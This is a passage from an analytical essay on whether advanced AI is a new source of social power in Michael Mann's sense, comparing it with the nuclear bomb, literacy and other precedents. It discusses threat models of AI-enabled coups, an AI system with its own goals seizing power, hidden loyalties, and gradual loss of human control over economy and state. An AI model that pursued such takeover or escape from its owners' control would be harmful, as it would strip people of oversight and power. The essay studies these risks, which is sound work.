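A further obstacle is that other people would have AI too. Open-weight models trail the best ones on sale by only about three months, so a plotter's advantage might not last. Three months would still be plenty of time to capture a government, since coups are usually over within days, but perhaps not enough to hold on to it.

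A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, argues that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it, so a system with its own goals could take power instead. Rulers have made this mistake with human soldiers. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys from distant countries and trained them as soldiers, partly because they had no local ties. In 1250 these soldiers, the Mamluks, killed the sultan and took over the country. The danger might deter a careful plotter, but it makes an attempt by anyone less careful even worse for everyone else.

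AI systems could also refuse to help. Patel wants models to have a robust sense of right and wrong, and points to Petrov and the East German guards who did not shoot in 1989. He admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", since an army would regard a model that disobeys orders as defective. The appeals court's ruling makes such models harder to sell to the Pentagon. If a company's restrictions can count as a supply-chain risk whatever its motives, the company could lose its military business by training a model to refuse unlawful orders.

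Thousands of copies of one AI model would probably all obey an order or all refuse it. Human commanders decide separately, which is why Xu's refusal did not stop other Chinese commanders from going into Beijing. A model that reliably refused to help with a coup could prevent it more surely than conscripts can, but a single successful change to the model's training could make every copy help.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that forbid AI systems, including those governments use, to help with coups, and tests of these systems for secret loyalties. They would also spread access to powerful AI among several organisations, so that each could check the others. But heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would have to adopt these rules, and Davidson and colleagues consider them the people most likely to stage a coup.

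## Does the case of the bomb settle how AI should be classified?

Someone who accepts Mann's list of four sources could rule out a fifth with an argument from precedent:

1. The bomb was the most destructive new technology of the twentieth century.
2. Sociologists rightly placed it within the existing sources of power, as a military means under political control.
3. Advanced AI is like the bomb in the respects that matter for classification.
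4. Therefore AI does not need a new source of power either.

If the argument works, researchers can save a lot of work by applying the result of eighty years of thinking about the bomb to AI. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons even if the argument fails.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of what nuclear weapons could do, but not of what they have done. The two bombs dropped on Japan killed perhaps 200,000 people by the end of 1945, while guns killed tens of millions during the century. The bomb's potential to end civilisation does not make it the hardest case for Mann's list. It would be the hardest case if destructiveness made something a source of power, because anything milder should then fit if the bomb did. But none of the four tests measures destruction, and only the test of power over others has much to do with it. The bomb did badly on the other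 three. Science came much closer to qualifying as a source of power, so it is a harder case for the list.

The second premise holds up fairly well, but its history complicates the case for leaving the list unchanged. In 1960 a defender of the usual three sources could have argued that the bomb should not change the list because gunpowder and the machine gun had not. Mann later added military power because campaigning against the bomb had drawn his attention to an old form of power that the list left out. AI could similarly draw attention to Heiskala's artefactual power, or to a form of power nobody has named yet. Mann told Adereth that he is always willing to be surprised by history, and that his work presents an orienting model with some flexibility.

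The third premise is the weakest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects the similarities that scholars usually give: both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to strategy and could do harm on a global scale. These similarities give governments good reason to worry about both, but they do not explain why the bomb failed to qualify as a source of social power. It failed because it serves few purposes, soldiers and heads of government hold it, and military rivalry drove most of its development.

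AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, and private companies train most of it. The companies' involvement doesn't make AI a new source of social power, since they already hold economic power, which is on Mann's list. AI may therefore fall under Mann's existing sources for reasons that have little to do with the bomb.

The table applies the four tests to both technologies and marks the verdicts that are open to serious dispute.

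| Test | The bomb | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serves many different goals | **Fails.** It deters attacks and brings some prestige, but governments have rarely used it to win concessions. | **Passes.** Firms, armies, ministries and political campaigners can all use the same models. |
| Has its own carrier group and network | **Fails (disputed).** Armed forces and heads of government hold it. E. P. Thompson saw the weapons-makers as a system of their own. | **Fails at present (disputed).** Companies and governments hold it, but AI systems might come to do the carriers' work. |
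| Develops by its own logic | **Mostly fails (disputed).** Military rivalry explains most of its growth, though the laboratories also pushed for new weapons. | **Unclear (disputed).** Commercial and military competition pays for it, but AI increasingly helps to design its successors. |
| Gives some people power over others | **Passes.** A government may give up an attack because it fears retaliation. | **Passes.** Companies can refuse access, and employers and governments can use AI to watch people or replace them. |

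The conclusion about AI's independent development could change soonest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces better AI systems. Its example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

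If models developed their successors, a historian explaining why a model had a particular ability would look first at what earlier models had discovered, much as one looks at disputes inside the Church to explain Luther. But investors or governments would still have paid for the chips and decided to start. Their role could be easy to miss. In his history of missile guidance, MacKenzie found that organisations had pushed for improvements that looked like natural technical progress. This recursion would make AI more independent of the existing sources of social power, perhaps much more, but not fully independent.

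### Organisation without people

Mann holds that each source of social power depends on organised people, a position he has called "organizational materialism", according to Schroeder. With gunpowder, the cannon was the tool and the army was the organisation.

The same division held for the bomb. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman writes that nuclear security is essentially about controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, which Russia reportedly still has, passed launch authority to lower ranks if an attack cut off the leadership. Rehman argues that with AI, people must also control a system that might outwit its makers.

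An AI system could take over part of the organisation. If it planned a campaign, managed the supply depots and directed the drones, it would do the work of the staff officers, clerks and soldiers who make up an army. The technology would then provide the organisation as well as the tool, which is the hardest problem for classifying AI by the example of the bomb.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) follows this possibility through the economy, culture and the state. It argues that all three serve people reasonably well mainly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60 percent for more than a century. People steer the economy and the state deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without meaning to, because work gets done only if enough of them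 turn up. Even very brutal states have depended on their subjects and have tended to collapse when they could not meet basic human needs.

If AI did most of the work, that limit would disappear. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. Unlike the coup that Davidson and colleagues fear, this could happen without anyone plotting it. A firm that kept people checking every decision would lose business to one that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from their rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same process in armies. No government could remove AI from its forces without being outmatched, and authority would pass to machines through many small decisions that each saved time or money.

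Oil has already had a milder effect of this kind, without becoming a source of social power itself. In 2011 Bahrain's government got most of its revenue from oil and charged no income tax, so it depended less on its citizens than most governments do. But it still needed armed men when mass protests began that February, and about 1,000 Saudi soldiers arrived in March to support it.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further than Kulveit and colleagues and treats autonomous AI as a new form of power. It argues that this power doesn't come from the law or the state or get its authority from them, and that AI may bypass the state except when the state is a customer. It draws a parallel with governmentality, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for managing a population through knowledge and administration more than legal command. But in Mann's theory, markets and churches don't get their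 power from the state either. If AI's power is independent of the state, it isn't political power, but it could still be economic power.

Mann's account of the state offers a better case for a new source of power. In his 1984 essay, Mann argues that states use military, economic and ideological techniques but add none of their own. He still treats the state as a separate source because it is organised differently, ruling a bounded territory from a centre. Landowners, merchants and other groups supported states for their own purposes, which required a permanent central staff that could act quickly. These groups then found the staff hard to control. Since it did different jobs for different groups, it could also play them off against one another.

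AI could follow a similar path. Companies, armies and ministries are adopting it for their own purposes and using it for many jobs, and they may come to find it indispensable. On Mann's reasoning, AI would not need a unique technique to become a source of social power.

AI does not yet have a distinct form of organisation. Mann remarks that General Motors rules the assembly of cars, not the territory around Detroit, and an AI company similarly runs a service within an existing economy. Copies of its model work for competing firms and may help both sides in a lawsuit. They have no common policy beyond what their developer trained into them. They may behave alike, but as with Marx's classes, having something in common does not make them a collective actor. The case for a new carrier group would be much stronger if copies working for different employers began to coordinate to pursue goals that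 none of those employers had set.

Even complete automation might not add a fifth source of social power, because machines could take over roles in the organisations that generate the existing four. Domhoff (2012), in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, defines organisations as sets of rules and roles that people develop to accomplish a particular purpose. People organise for many purposes, but in his view only economic, political, military and religious organisations generate much power over a whole society. By this definition, an army would still be an army if machines filled most of its roles, and a bank without clerks would still have economic power.

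That could matter more than a fifth source would. Domhoff draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied hundreds of accounts of small societies and found that ordinary members of hunting and gathering groups restrained would-be rulers with gossip, shunning and, if necessary, murder. In Domhoff's account, ordinary people could no longer replace their leaders once permanent hierarchies arose. They could still desert or refuse to work, but a ruler served by machines would not have to fear that. Domhoff's definition also assumes that people choose the purposes. If AI systems chose them, neither his theory nor Mann's would clearly apply, because both explain power among human beings.

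For now, AI depends heavily on people. Somebody has to own the chips, employ the technicians and sign the contract for electricity, and the courts have to enforce that contract. The machines are also exposed to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues write that data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that underground ones would take three to five times as long to build, at a total cost of several hundred billion dollars. An insider could ruin a training run for less money than a missile strike would cost.

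Dependence alone cannot disqualify AI as a source of social power, since every army depends on farmers. Society can also come to depend on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to become like the power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense disruption. A government could keep the legal right to shut AI down but find the disruption too great to use it.

As long as owners can direct their AI systems, their control of AI may simply be a very large amount of economic or political power. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about nine tenths of American oil around 1880, and historians have described it without needing a new category of power. This argument works much less well for a company that has lost control of its models.

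### How the choice of comparison steers the answer

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two technology executives, compares AI rivalry with nuclear deterrence. Suppose China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the Americans kept control of it, they could dominate China, and if they lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either way, China would have a reason to sabotage the project, and Americans who expected sabotage would have a reason not to try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering, escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and end in missile strikes.

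In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, whereas in the AI version it threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, so it has to know how far the rival has got. Rehman recalls that British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still doubted the evidence. He expects no equivalent for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, and think that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' projects. But a company's own researchers might not know that their model had crossed the threshold, and then reading their messages would not help.

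In this comparison, states are the main actors and companies' data centres are mostly targets, so AI looks like military power between states. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the comparison partly for this reason. They mention electricity, ordinary software and the printing press, but prefer nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because the other comparisons "fail to emphasize" the dangers to national security. That is a reasonable way to get the attention of defence officials, but it is circular as evidence about what kind of power AI is, because the comparison was chosen partly for making AI look like military power.

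Much of *Superintelligence Strategy* does not fit the comparison with nuclear weapons. It predicts that AI chips will become the "currency" of economic power, because large numbers of capable AI agents could replace skilled workers and so turn capital into labour. It also warns that businesses could hand over decisions to AI until nobody can take them back. A rival state can sabotage a training run, but it can't easily stop a company in another country from replacing its managers with software.

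*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that it relies mainly on nuclear arms control because the dangers are of similar size and because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. It acknowledges that telecommunications standards and chemical weapons treaties offer useful lessons, but sets them aside because using several frameworks would "fragment" the argument. This choice makes some sense for a paper about military AI, but the fact that a comparison is convenient for readers doesn't show that nuclear weapons and AI are alike.

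Makrehchi draws different advice from each of three comparisons. The comparison with nuclear technology suggests that AI needs containment, outside audits and liability rules. The Industrial Revolution suggests retraining workers and keeping markets competitive. The history of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones suggests that a few companies will make AI and very many people will use it. Makrehchi thinks the three comparisons complement one another. In Mann's terms, the first points towards military and political power and the other two mostly towards economic power, so a writer who used only one comparison would probably classify AI under the kind of power it points to.

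Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. They cover the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that the comparison can be useful for three main purposes, even where the technologies differ greatly.

The case of the bomb gives scholars concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry precisely. It also shows how proposals for international control can fail. In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead and rejected it, so an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage will probably fail too. Still, because governments seriously discussed such a plan, equally ambitious proposals for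 AI are easier to consider.

This is a good defence of using the comparison to help make policy, but it does not support the argument from precedent, which needs AI and the bomb to be alike in the respects that decide classification. Several of the lessons Hatz reports depend on differences between AI and the bomb. For example, scholars conclude that an agency modelled on the IAEA would struggle to inspect software. Scholars in the review also tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses.

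Hatz included only works that explicitly used nuclear history and made recommendations from it, so all 43 were written by people who already thought the comparison worth making. The number therefore doesn't measure how well the comparison fits, either. The works' focus also shifted over time, from the 1940s attempts to control the bomb to later treaties and regulators. Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

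Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, would use different precedents. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence would be a "non-kinetic" technology. It would not blow anything up by itself and could have a military effect only through something physical, such as a fighter jet or a water plant. Dumbacher therefore compares it with the internet, the use of radio frequencies and automation, and expects it to change international security mainly through information. For instance, an AI-made forgery might mislead a president's staff, or people might stop trusting reliable sources.

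Dumbacher expects controls on AGI to be weak, like those on cyberattacks and automation. Governments have made binding treaties about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but United Nations expert groups have produced non-binding recommendations on cyberattacks. No international agreement restricts automation, although armies have used it since the Second World War. Dumbacher notes that people also compared earlier information technologies with nuclear weapons, even though scholars found those comparisons misleading.

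Dumbacher usefully draws on several cases, but her line between kinetic and non-kinetic technologies is hard to draw for AI. She lists automation as non-kinetic and autonomy, including weapons that operate without people, as kinetic. AI belongs under both headings, since one model could schedule repairs and another could steer a drone. She also overstates how informal the controls on non-kinetic technologies have been. The International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations, for example, are a binding treaty. Governments obey them largely because everyone's signals suffer if they don't, and no such shared interest protects governments from cyberattacks. The strength of international rules may therefore depend more on what governments gain from them than on whether a technology is kinetic.

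In Mann's terms, Dumbacher's comparison highlights AI's ideological side, because it concerns what people believe. Her precedents suggest that AI could serve all four sources of power without becoming a source itself, as radio did when churches, advertisers, armies and governments used it.

### What one precedent can establish

A single case can refute a general claim, so anyone who thinks that every technology that transforms war must be a new source of power has to explain why the bomb was not one. But the bomb cannot show that no technology will ever be a new source. Hatz reports that some historians of nuclear policy similarly say of their own work that they have only one case and cannot know what would have happened if people had acted differently.

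A rough calculation shows how little one case can tell us. Suppose every major technology had the same chance of being a new source of power. Even if that chance were 95 percent, a single technology would still fail to be one 5 percent of the time. If we add literacy, coinage, gunpowder, steam and electricity to the bomb, we have six technologies and no new source among them. The chance could still be as high as 39 percent, because at that level all six would fail to be new sources about 5 percent of the time. These figures are only an illustration, since technologies are not random draws. Six cases are better evidence than one, but they still leave a lot of room for an exception.

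Literacy is probably a better precedent for AI than the bomb, because many groups had it and used it for many purposes. Mann describes how scribes in Mesopotamia first used writing to keep the accounts of temple storehouses, and later to help govern the first empires. By about 1000 BC, alphabets had made writing much easier to learn. States lost control of the technique they had invented as traders, village priests and peoples such as the Phoenicians and Greeks took it up, and the power of these groups came to rival that of the despotic empires. Techniques have also passed from private hands to states, as when the Soviet state adopted methods of surveillance and accounting that capitalist companies had pioneered.

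Writing therefore helped change who held power more than once, without becoming a source of power itself. If AI follows the same course, today's leading companies may lose control of it to governments, or to anyone who can run an open-weight model, and Mann's four sources will be enough to describe the result. But writing spread through people who learned it and could use it for themselves or against their employers. None of the six technologies could do the scribe's job without the scribe, so they don't show how to classify a technology that can.
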